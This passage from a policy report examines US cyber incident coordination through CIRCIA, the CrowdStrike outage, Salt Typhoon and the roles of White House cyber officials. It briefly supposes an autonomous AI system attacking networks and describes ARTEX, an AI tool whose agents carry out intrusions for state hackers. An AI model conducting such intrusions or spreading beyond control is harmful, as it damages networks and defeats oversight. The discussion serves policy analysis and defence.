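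Industry's main objection is that companies would have to report the same incident several times. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defense contractors must already report incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and that public companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Companies also object to the cost and to the number of organizations covered, which would be about 316,000 under CISA's 2024 proposal, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

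National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposal would also excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had reported to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. This could remove much of the duplication for defense contractors, but only if the Pentagon and CISA sign such an agreement. The exemption would probably not help with investor disclosures, which contain little of the technical detail CISA wants. Until CISA publishes the final rule, nobody outside government can judge how well it deals with the problem.

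### Which agency should a victim call?

Colonial acted reasonably in calling the FBI first. The call put the company in touch with agents who knew DarkSide and may have helped recover the ransom. But relying on the FBI to involve CISA worked only because the agents did so promptly, and CISA still did not get the technical evidence quickly.

The safer course is to call the FBI and CISA on the first day and let the response firm send technical evidence to both, as Colonial eventually did with Mandiant. If an essential service is failing, the company should also call its sector agency, which can help find substitutes. Pipeline companies must now report incidents to CISA, and many other companies will have to once the CIRCIA rule takes effect.

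None of this creates the single point of contact that Blount wanted. Under CIRCIA, CISA will collect reports and share them with other agencies, but it will not take over the FBI's investigation or the Department of Energy's work on fuel supply.

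## The CrowdStrike update failure, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The disruption was much wider than the Colonial shutdown three years earlier, though it was caused by a mistake rather than a criminal attack. The crashed computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and 911 centers. The insurance company Parametrix put the losses at $5.4 billion, a figure Representative Eric Swalwell cited that September at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

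### How one file crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer rather than just one program.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small settings files that defined the suspicious behavior the sensor looked for. These went to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day, even to those that had chosen to stay on an older version.

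CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch dating from February. A new feature in the sensor defined 21 fields for describing suspicious behavior, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every settings file for the feature had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. All 12 of the company's automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

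The July 19 file required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's automated checker approved the file because the checker was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike already had a connection to every sensor, so it did not have to find computers to reach, as a worm does. The company has not published a minute-by-minute count of crashes, but 8.5 million spread evenly over the 78 minutes that the file was available would be about 109,000 a minute. That is more than the 75,000 victims that researchers first counted for the whole Slammer outbreak. The timing probably limited the damage in the United States, because it was just after midnight in Washington and computers that were switched off never received the file.

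### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

Withdrawing the file protected every machine that had not yet downloaded it. Many machines that had the file kept crashing, because the sensor loads early when Windows starts. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the basic parts of Windows, then delete the file and restart.

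If the disk was encrypted, the technician might also need a recovery key. Experts quoted in The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* said many organizations had not kept track of their keys, and some had probably stored them on computers that had also crashed. A technician at a New York hedge fund said each machine took 10 to 15 minutes to fix. By Friday afternoon he had fixed 50, and his team had thousands left. At 10 to 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken 1.4 million to 2.1 million hours.

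Some machines were easier to repair than others. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) states that most customers could just restart and receive a safe file. This seems too optimistic, because Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified at the hearing, said that repairs were manual at first and that most of the recovery came after the company automated them. Nobody has published a count of machines by type of repair.

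The times below are Eastern. The release and withdrawal times come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and the recovery figures from its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| When | Time since release | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 19, 12:09 a.m. | – | CrowdStrike releases the file |
| 1:27 a.m. | 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 4 a.m. | Almost 4 hours | The Situation Room calls Anne Neuberger, the White House cyber adviser |
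| Just before 6 a.m. | Almost 6 hours | CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, says that a fix is out |
| 11:30 a.m. | Over 11 hours | CISA issues its first alert |
| By July 21 | About 2 days | Microsoft releases a repair tool that runs from a USB drive |
| July 22 | 3 days | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| July 24, 8 p.m. | Almost 6 days | Over 97% of Windows sensors are online |
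| July 29, 8 p.m. | Almost 11 days | About 99% are online, which is within the normal weekly variation |

Recovery therefore took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file. The percentages may overstate the recovery, because they cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed.

Services could take even longer to recover than computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its system for matching crews to flights could not catch up once it was running again. American and United returned to near-normal schedules sooner. At the hearing, Mark Green, the committee's chairman, suggested that American had done better because some of its systems were set up differently, but he was unsure of the details. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and both companies replied that Delta had turned down their offers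 of help.

### Who coordinated the response

CrowdStrike and Microsoft led the technical work. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, worked with CrowdStrike on a faster fix for machines in its Azure cloud, and shared information with Amazon and Google, whose cloud customers had the same problem.

CISA mainly passed on information. Its first alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), came ten hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update and sent customers to the company for instructions. The alert also warned that criminals were exploiting the outage by posing as CrowdStrike support staff or offering fake repair tools. This warning was probably CISA's most useful contribution, since thousands of tired technicians were looking for repair tools.

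CISA later called the response a success for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with technology companies, including CrowdStrike. CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) says the partnership held online meetings with over 1,000 representatives of federal agencies and helped speed up repairs, but gives no figures for the time saved.

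At the White House, Neuberger described an interagency task force that went through the country's services one at a time, including power, hospitals, 911 and the suicide hotline. Later on Friday, a senior official said that flights had resumed and 911 centers were taking calls, but that staff were still assessing hospitals and ground transportation. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights at airlines' request. On July 23, the Transportation Department opened an investigation into Delta's treatment of passengers.

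Much of the reporting of problems bypassed the federal government. The American Hospital Association told Microsoft and CrowdStrike directly about disruptions to patient care. An information-sharing network run by the Center for Internet Security arranged an emergency call on July 19 between state and local governments and CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, according to the center's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

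The outage hit some of the responders too. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, listed CISA, Customs and Border Protection and the Social Security Administration among the affected agencies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the outage also affected the Justice Department. There is no public evidence that this slowed the federal response. Such disruption could matter more in an attack that spread through the tools responders use to protect their own computers.

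### How officials ruled out an attack

At first, it was reasonable to suspect an attack. Millions of computers had failed after an update from a trusted supplier, and such updates had previously let Russian hackers into the systems of SolarWinds' customers and brought NotPetya into Ukraine. Part of Microsoft's cloud had also failed the day before, for unrelated reasons.

Officials could say by Friday morning that the outage was not an attack, mostly because CrowdStrike had told them so. Neuberger phoned Kurtz, who assured her that nobody had attacked the company. CISA's 11:30 alert also attributed the finding to CrowdStrike. Nothing has emerged since to contradict it, and the company's technical analysis explains in detail how the failure happened without an attack. But a supplier's word is not always enough, because hackers can be in its network without its knowledge, as they were at SolarWinds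 for well over a year.

The cause mattered because an attack and a faulty update called for nearly opposite responses. If hackers had taken over CrowdStrike's update system, CISA might have ordered agencies to disconnect Falcon, as it had with SolarWinds' Orion software. With a faulty update, disconnecting Falcon would have cut machines off from the corrected file and removed a working defense just as criminals were looking for victims. Technicians could also delete the bad file without first copying the disk as evidence.

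### A cyber incident without an adversary

The outage counts as a cyber incident under PPD-41, which does not require malice. It was probably a significant cyber incident, because 911 systems failed and hospitals cancelled surgeries, both demonstrable harms to public health and safety. This would put it at Level 3 or above on the severity scale, though no rating is on public record. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the outages "were not caused by security incidents" but had become "national security events".

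The FBI had little of its usual work to do because there was no attacker to identify or pursue. It could still check the company's account and investigate the criminals who exploited the outage. The intelligence agencies could watch whether foreign governments exploited it too, and what they learned from it. At the hearing, Green quoted Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, as calling the outage a "dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us".

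An autonomous AI incident would fall between this case and an ordinary intrusion. There might be no one to arrest, but investigators would still have to trace what the software had done and where it was going next. Responders to the CrowdStrike failure didn't have to do this because the file did nothing new after it reached a machine.

There is no public sign that the government formed a Cyber UCG. Neuberger mentioned only a task force, and CISA credited its own partnership with industry in its account. The lack of any mention of a UCG is stronger evidence here that none was formed than it was for WannaCry or Colonial, because officials had no investigation to protect.

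Still, PPD-41 may have required a group. Parametrix estimated that the outage affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, so at least one victim was probably on Homeland Security's confidential list of critical owners. But officials may not have considered a software failure to be a significant cyber incident. They have rarely applied the label even to attacks. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025) studied SolarWinds, Colonial and the 2024 attack on the health payments company Change Healthcare, and found that only SolarWinds had met the threshold. The paper argues that not meeting it hampered coordination in the other two.

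A Cyber UCG could not have repaired computers faster, but it might have helped send scarce technicians where they were needed most. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said that rural communities could have waited days for the right person to arrive. Ezell asked what CrowdStrike had done for such places, and Meyers said he would have to get back to him.

### The risk in CrowdStrike's access

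CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file at least two and a half hours before the Situation Room called Neuberger. No agency could have done this, because none can change files on millions of private computers. In 2021, the FBI needed a warrant and several weeks to remove hackers' files from hundreds of Exchange servers.

The same access made CrowdStrike a single point of failure, because one mistake could reach every customer at once. The company could correct the mistake remotely only on machines that still worked. An AI developer might be in a similar position if its system started attacking other networks. The developer could perhaps stop the system in minutes, but this would not repair the damage already done.

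At the hearing, members asked whether security software should be in the kernel. Swalwell said some of CrowdStrike's competitors had called its kernel access dangerous. Meyers replied that kernel access lets a security product see everything on the machine, block threats and notice when an intruder tries to disable it. When Representative Laurel Lee asked whether there was any other way, he said only that this was the most effective one. This is a fair defense of kernel access, but it does not explain why CrowdStrike sent the files to everyone at once when the kernel would read them.

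Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the industry's dependence on a few suppliers and called for a wider variety of them. CrowdStrike counted 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 states as customers. Axios reported that CISA had picked the company in 2021 to support some of its security programs. If customers were spread across more suppliers, a single error would crash fewer machines. But smaller suppliers might test their updates less thoroughly, and officials would have more companies to call in an emergency.

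### The hearing and the changes that followed

The committee had asked for Kurtz, but CrowdStrike sent Meyers, who ran its threat intelligence work. He apologized and said the company had "let our customers down". Green asked whether an AI system had decided to release the update. Meyers said it had not, and that the update had gone out through a routine process.

Swalwell pointed out that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007, 17 years before CrowdStrike's failure. Symantec had then begun releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel, and built a way to restore broken machines automatically. CrowdStrike could have learned from this.

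CrowdStrike paused these updates after the outage and planned to resume them on August 7, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024). It corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check how many values it has before reading them, and hired two outside firms to review its code. It also began testing settings files on its own machines and releasing them in stages, as it already did with new versions of the sensor. This was probably the most important change, because if the July file had gone to 1% of machines first and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem before the next stage, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

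Customers can now delay or refuse the settings files, and Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. But a hospital that delays updates by a day to avoid a faulty one also gets protection against new attacks a day later, which could be a serious disadvantage against attackers who use AI to work faster.

Some experts wanted the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate, and Meyers promised to cooperate, but the board never published a report. The most detailed public explanation of the failure is therefore CrowdStrike's own.

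Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer updates and ways to do more of their work outside the kernel. In 2025 it began giving some of them early access to tools for working outside the kernel. It also released Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a Windows computer that fails to start download a repair from Microsoft. This could have spared many technicians a trip to each machine in July 2024, as long as the machine could still reach a network.

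## Salt Typhoon and the telephone carriers

When the CrowdStrike update failed in July 2024, Chinese hackers had probably been inside American telephone networks for well over a year, and the FBI had only recently begun to investigate. Microsoft named the hackers Salt Typhoon, using "Typhoon" as its label for groups it links to the Chinese state. US officials now call them Salt Typhoon too. China denies responsibility (Tucker, 2024, *Chinese spies infiltrated yet another U.S. telecom and accessed private conversations*).

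Salt Typhoon was spying, and the carriers' customers never lost service, so the agencies had more time to respond than in any of the earlier cases except SolarWinds. Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, has broken into American infrastructure, apparently to prepare to disrupt it in a crisis.

### What the hackers reached

On November 13, 2024, CISA and the FBI said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance, and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

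The hackers took the call records of a large number of customers, many of them around Washington. These records show who contacted whom and when, but not what was said. Anne Neuberger, the White House cyber adviser, said the hackers wanted to identify the phones' owners and then spy on the calls and texts of anyone useful. She estimated that fewer than 100 people were directly affected, according to CyberScoop's *White House*. Officials believe the targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office.

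A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. A list of wiretap targets could tell Chinese intelligence which of its spies the FBI was watching. The hackers may have reached the wiretap systems at AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by MeriTalk. But the government has not said which systems they reached or how, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025).

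The White House confirmed eight victims among US carriers on December 4, 2024, and a ninth on December 27. A senior official said the operation may have been under way for two years or more, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). The number of victims could be higher, because the hackers erased logs and many carriers had kept too few. At one carrier, a single administrator account gave the hackers access to more than 100,000 routers.

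Besides the carriers, the hackers broke into a National Guard network and took administrators' passwords and network diagrams, according to a Defense Department report described in ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*. Between January 2023 and March 2024, they stole 1,462 network configuration files linked to about 70 government and infrastructure organizations. Such files can help them break into other networks. By August 2025, the known victims included at least 200 companies in 80 countries, and investigators had traced the group's activity back to 2019, The Independent reported.

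### How the government found them

CISA's staff saw the hackers first, on federal networks, but did not know what they had found. "We saw this before we understood it was Salt Typhoon," Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. CISA's findings and tips from companies helped law enforcement get copies of servers the hackers had rented. Those servers showed how far the campaign extended, so agencies could warn victims who did not know they had been hacked.

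CISA and the FBI issued the first public statement on the case on October 25, 2024, and credited the FBI with identifying the activity at carriers. Both accounts can be true, since CISA was looking at federal networks and the FBI at the carriers. The government's own detection was still an improvement on SolarWinds, where a private company had to tell the government that hackers were inside federal agencies.

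The discovery came late, though. An FBI official said in early December 2024 that the bureau had begun investigating about six months earlier. If the hackers had been inside for two years by December, they had about 18 months before the investigation started. CISA has not said when it first saw the hackers, so outsiders cannot tell how long officials took to connect the two sets of intrusions.

### Who did what

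| Body | Role | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | Investigated and notified victims | Needed the carriers' consent or a warrant to search their networks |
| CISA | Hunted for the hackers on federal networks, helped carriers and published guidance | Could not make carriers follow its advice |
| NSA | Supplied intelligence and helped write the guidance | Generally may not monitor traffic inside the United States |
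| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks | Reversed the ruling within a year |
| Treasury | Imposed sanctions | Could not remove anyone from a network |
| White House | Coordinated the agencies and met with carriers' executives | Had to persuade the carriers to act |

The White House reportedly formed a Cyber UCG on October 8, 2024, about four months after the FBI started investigating and days after the press reported on the wiretap systems (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Agencies may well have worked together informally before then. The UCG met daily to investigate the campaign and help carriers respond.

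The Congressional Research Service counts the Salt Typhoon group as the fourth publicly known Cyber Unified Coordination Group, after those for SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and the war in Ukraine. It calls the criteria for forming one "equivocal and inconsistently applied". Officials also don't have to tell Congress when they form one.

On November 22, Neuberger and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, met carriers' executives to share intelligence, according to NTD's *White House Officials Meet With Telecom Executives Over China Hack* (2024). On December 3, CISA (2024) published technical guidance with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. By then the Cyber UCG had existed for eight weeks, and a CISA official said investigators were "still figuring out" how far the hackers had got.

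The government also gave carriers guides to hunting for the hackers, and one carrier used a guide to discover that it was the ninth victim. This is the clearest public sign that the coordinated effort achieved something a carrier had not managed alone, though it depended on carriers being willing to search their own networks.

Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI contacted the people whose calls or texts the hackers had taken, but left carriers to notify the much larger group whose call records were stolen. The carriers could reach these customers, but they had a commercial reason to say little, and without good logs they might not have known whom to tell.

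Treasury announced its sanctions in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service says the sanctions targeted a person and a company for enabling Salt Typhoon. Treasury linked only the company, Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, to the group. It accused the man of involvement in a separate hack of the department. Sanctions can make it harder for a contractor to do business abroad, but they probably matter little to one whose main customer is the Chinese government.

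CISA also had a role as the sector agency for communications. The sector's emergency response plan was nearly ten years old. It left out some current organizations and gave duties to others that no longer existed.

### Encrypted messaging and wiretaps

The case put two parts of the government's advice in conflict. On December 3, 2024, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, encouraged Americans to use encrypted calls and messages. Two weeks later CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encryption. With this encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so a hacker inside a carrier's network would see only scrambled text.

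Strong encryption would also keep an FBI agent with a court order from reading the messages, and the FBI has argued for years that it hides evidence of serious crimes. On the same call with reporters, an FBI official recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that a company can unlock under a court order. Someone following the FBI's advice might therefore choose a different app from someone following CISA's.

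Critics of the FBI's position say Salt Typhoon proved their point, because foreign spies had apparently reached the systems that carriers built for lawful wiretaps. The FBI can reply that poor security was to blame. An intruder who controls a carrier's routers might be able to intercept ordinary calls even without a wiretap system. The public evidence does not show which route the hackers used to get the calls and texts, so the argument about wiretap systems remains unsettled. But for an official who was a likely target that December, CISA's advice was clearly safer, since the hackers were still inside the carriers.

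PPD-41 does not help with this kind of disagreement, which was about a policy much older than the incident.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to explain how the hackers got in. President Biden ordered its creation after the SolarWinds hack, and it began work in 2022 with experts from government and industry. It was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

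The board published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j; a group of young hackers called Lapsus$; and a 2023 Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service, which the board blamed on avoidable mistakes by Microsoft. It never reviewed SolarWinds or the 2021 Exchange break-ins, although the Congressional Research Service says the board was meant to convene whenever officials formed a Cyber UCG. It began examining Salt Typhoon in 2024.

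On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, acting Homeland Security secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board. His memo, quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited dismissed members to reapply. Christopher Krebs, the former CISA director whom Trump fired in 2020, had left the board two days earlier.

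Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said new leaders should be able to decide the board's future, including whether it was the best way to examine intrusions. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that Trump would "stack" the board with loyalists and delay the inquiry, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department warned that new committees would tell the president what he wanted to hear.

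In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked for the board to be reinstated. They wrote that the inquiry had been "effectively terminated" and that the public would not get a full account of how the hackers had succeeded (*Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). They also listed SolarWinds among the board's investigations, which seems to be a mistake.

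Green's case for letting a new administration choose its own members was reasonable, but it does not explain why the department left the board empty, or why it did not let the existing members finish an open inquiry first. Still, the board had no power to demand documents, so it might not have learned much from reluctant carriers.

Two bills from late 2026 would create a successor. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes one by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, for an independent five-member board with subpoena power. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the other on November 18. It would put a board inside CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Both boards would also cover AI. Markey's seems better suited to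 a case like Salt Typhoon, where investigators would need records from companies and might have to criticize CISA.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the FCC ruled that the 1994 wiretap law already required carriers to secure their networks against hackers. It based the ruling on a provision that carriers must make sure nobody intercepts calls on their premises without lawful authority. The commission also proposed making carriers certify each year that they had a security plan.

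Neuberger had urged all five commissioners to support stronger rules. "We know that voluntary cyber security practices are inadequate," she said. The break-ins were good evidence for this, since carriers had been relying on voluntary practices. She also said she had asked British officials whether their mandatory rules would have prevented the attack, and that they told her "we would have found it faster" and contained it faster. This is a modest claim, but the officials were judging their own country's rules.

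The FCC rescinded the ruling in a two-to-one vote on November 20, 2025, though Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) dates the reversal to December. According to that article, the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, called the ruling "neither lawful nor effective" and preferred voluntary agreements in which the major carriers promised to strengthen their networks. Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat, dissented because she thought unenforceable agreements would not stop state-backed hackers.

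Carr's legal objection has some force, since the commission had drawn a broad security duty from a provision about wiretaps. His claim that the ruling was ineffective is harder to assess, because the ruling lasted only ten months and there is no sign that the commission ever used it against a carrier.

Congress could settle the legal question by writing the duty into law. In November 2025, a week before the vote, Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden called for mandatory minimum standards (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has Ignored Multiple Requests*, 2025). The following September, however, Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill for voluntary standards. A group from government and industry would write the standards (Starks, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom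 cybersecurity*, 2026), and the bill provides for independent certification (DiMolfetta, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, 2026). Cruz had praised the FCC's reversal, so Warner may have accepted voluntary standards to win his support.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and that incoming committee leaders have promised more oversight of the FCC. Democrats could pass a bill to revive mandatory standards, but Trump could veto it.

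### Are the hackers gone?

Nobody has shown publicly that the Salt Typhoon hackers are out of the carriers' networks. On December 4, 2024, Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said she did not believe any of the affected carriers had fully removed them. AT&T and Verizon have since said that their networks are secure.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, spent months asking AT&T and Verizon for proof. They told her that the security firm Mandiant had reviewed their networks, but would not give her the reviews and stopped Mandiant from releasing them. In February 2026 she asked Cruz to call their chief executives to testify. His office replied that the committee had already discussed Salt Typhoon at a hearing in December.

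The carriers may have good reason to keep the reviews from the public, because a detailed review could show hackers where a network is weak. But that is a poor reason to refuse a senator who could read them in confidence.

*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives a more favorable account. It says that cooperation between companies and the government led to "the containment of threat actors domestically", and that the FBI has praised this cooperation. Wiley advises companies and trade associations, and was arguing for a longer extension of a law that protects companies when they share information about threats. Containment is also a limited claim, because contained hackers could still have access to machines they had reached before.

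Seven Democratic members of the US Congress (2025) asked the administration in June 2025 who was leading the response, whether carriers were still compromised and which coordinating groups remained. No public answer is known. The White House also has not said when the Cyber UCG dissolved, if it has.

CISA has its own unclassified report on weaknesses in the phone network, but Warner and Wyden say the administration refuses to release it. Much of the evidence that could answer the question is not public, including that report, the Mandiant reviews and the review board's unfinished inquiry.

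Salt Typhoon may also have other ways back in. In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, years after regulators had tried to remove them. One carrier's network appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns* (SC Media) identifies the carrier as China Mobile and adds that the committee did not accuse company employees of taking part.

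The Cyber UCG met every day, and PPD-41's meetings and shared guidance suit a slow spying campaign much better than a worm, so lack of time does not explain this outcome. But no one in the group could order a carrier to replace old equipment or prove that the hackers had left.

### Salt Typhoon and AI attack tools

On November 25, 2026, Microsoft said that Salt Typhoon was among several Chinese and North Korean state groups that had started using ARTEX, an AI attack tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. A person using ARTEX sets a goal, and AI agents carry out most of the intrusion. The other Chinese groups Microsoft named were Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Microsoft's published examples mostly concern Storm-0940, and Microsoft has not publicly linked Salt Typhoon's use of ARTEX to American carriers.

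ARTEX would be an odd choice for the kind of spying Salt Typhoon did in 2024, when it erased its tracks and stayed hidden for months. By default, the tool does not conceal its activity, and its rapid bursts of requests stand out in logs. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warned that future versions might be quieter. Salt Typhoon may be using ARTEX to find new targets quickly, then switching to slower methods once it has broken in.

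This noise could help defenders notice an intrusion early, but only if the carriers now keep the logs that many of them lacked in 2024.

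## Who coordinates from the White House

In the Salt Typhoon case, White House staff brought the agencies together and pressed the carriers' executives, but they could not give orders to either group. Who does the coordinating, and under what legal authority, has changed several times since 2009. One president created a post for it, the next abolished that post, and Congress then wrote a stronger version into law. In November 2026 the White House removed the official in that post and announced another reorganization.

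### The first coordinator, 2009–2018

President Obama announced in May 2009 that he would appoint a cybersecurity coordinator on the staff of the National Security Council, which helps the president get departments to work together. The coordinator ran no agency. PPD-41 later made the coordinator chair of the Cyber Response Group, the committee that settles policy during an incident. Rob Joyce, who came from the NSA, was coordinator during WannaCry and NotPetya.

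Presidents could create and eliminate the post at their discretion (DeBacker, 2021, *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*). In May 2018, a month after John Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser, the council's staff eliminated it. They said that two senior directors already handled cyber policy, and that removing a layer of management would make the staff more efficient and accountable. The post had no legal powers, but the senior directors ranked lower, so they probably had more trouble getting cabinet departments to listen.

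Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied the results from November 2018 to September 2020. The council told them that its senior director for cyber had taken over the coordinator's duties, according to Defense One's *Watchdog calls for White House cyber director* (2020). But GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found it unclear which official was ultimately responsible for coordinating the national cyber strategy and holding agencies to it. CyberScoop reported that the strategy's implementation plan lacked goals and timelines for dozens of priority activities, including some in incident response, and did not identify the resources needed for 160 activities. The council's staff neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to improve these documents.

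GAO's findings concern planning. They do not show that anyone responded more slowly to an incident because the coordinator had gone.

### Congress creates the National Cyber Director

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers, officials and outside experts that Congress set up to propose a cyber strategy, recommended creating a National Cyber Director in March 2020. Its chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were among those who asked for GAO's review, according to MeriTalk. GAO did its own research, but its call for the post was not fully independent of the commission's.

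Congress created the position of National Cyber Director on January 1, 2021, in the annual defense bill. The director needs Senate confirmation and heads an office in the Executive Office of the President. The table summarizes the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section and DeBacker's reading of it.

| Subject | What the director may do | What the director may not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budgets | Review agencies' annual proposals and advise whether they fit national policy | Force an agency to change its proposal |
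| Response plans | Lead the writing of joint plans for the President's approval, and ensure that agencies rehearse and update them | Change the powers of any agency head |
| Investigations | Ensure that agencies have agreed plans | Direct a search, arrest, seizure or disruption operation |
| Military and intelligence operations | Support plans that combine offense and defense | Direct or interfere with an operation |
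| Secret intelligence | Advise the President | Change its classification |

The law also requires the director to ensure that agencies respond according to the plans, but it gives the director no way to compel them. DeBacker concludes that the director's influence depends on politics and on a good relationship with the president. But he notes that the president can strengthen the post by delegating some presidential powers to it, including the power to approve response plans. The president can do this because the Senate confirms the director.

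The law covers incidents that have the "purpose or effect" of causing serious harm, so the director's planning duties would apply to serious harm caused by an autonomous AI system even if nobody intended it. The law also calls for plans that delegate authority to the right level in advance. If an AI system were spreading within minutes, an FBI or CISA duty officer who already had a plan would be more useful than a coordinator who still had to call a meeting.

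### Two cyber officials in one White House

In January 2021, before the new office opened, President Biden made Anne Neuberger deputy national security adviser for cyber, a new and more senior job on the National Security Council staff. The first National Cyber Director, Chris Inglis, took office that July. By then the SolarWinds and Exchange coordination groups had disbanded, and Colonial had restarted its pipeline.

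By law, the director is the president's "principal advisor" on cybersecurity policy and strategy, but as DeBacker explains, the president may still take advice from anyone. In practice, Neuberger remained the main White House official in emergencies, including the CrowdStrike failure and Salt Typhoon, although Harry Coker was National Cyber Director during both.

The director's office concentrated on longer-term work. It led development of the March 2023 national cybersecurity strategy, according to Dark Reading's *President Trump to Nominate Former RNC Official as National Cyber Director*. Inglis had resigned that February, and Kemba Walden was acting director until Coker arrived in December.

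It was workable to have one official handle emergencies and another prepare for them, but the director's work on preparing the response had mixed results at best. The government missed its own end-of-2024 target for updating the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The director was not solely at fault, because CISA was writing the update, but the law makes the director responsible for ensuring that agencies update such plans.

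The overlap continued after both officials left. In early 2025, Trump reportedly chose Alexei Bulazel as the National Security Council's senior director for cyber, and Dark Reading predicted that he and the next National Cyber Director would share the job of advising the president.

### Sean Cairncross and the AI models

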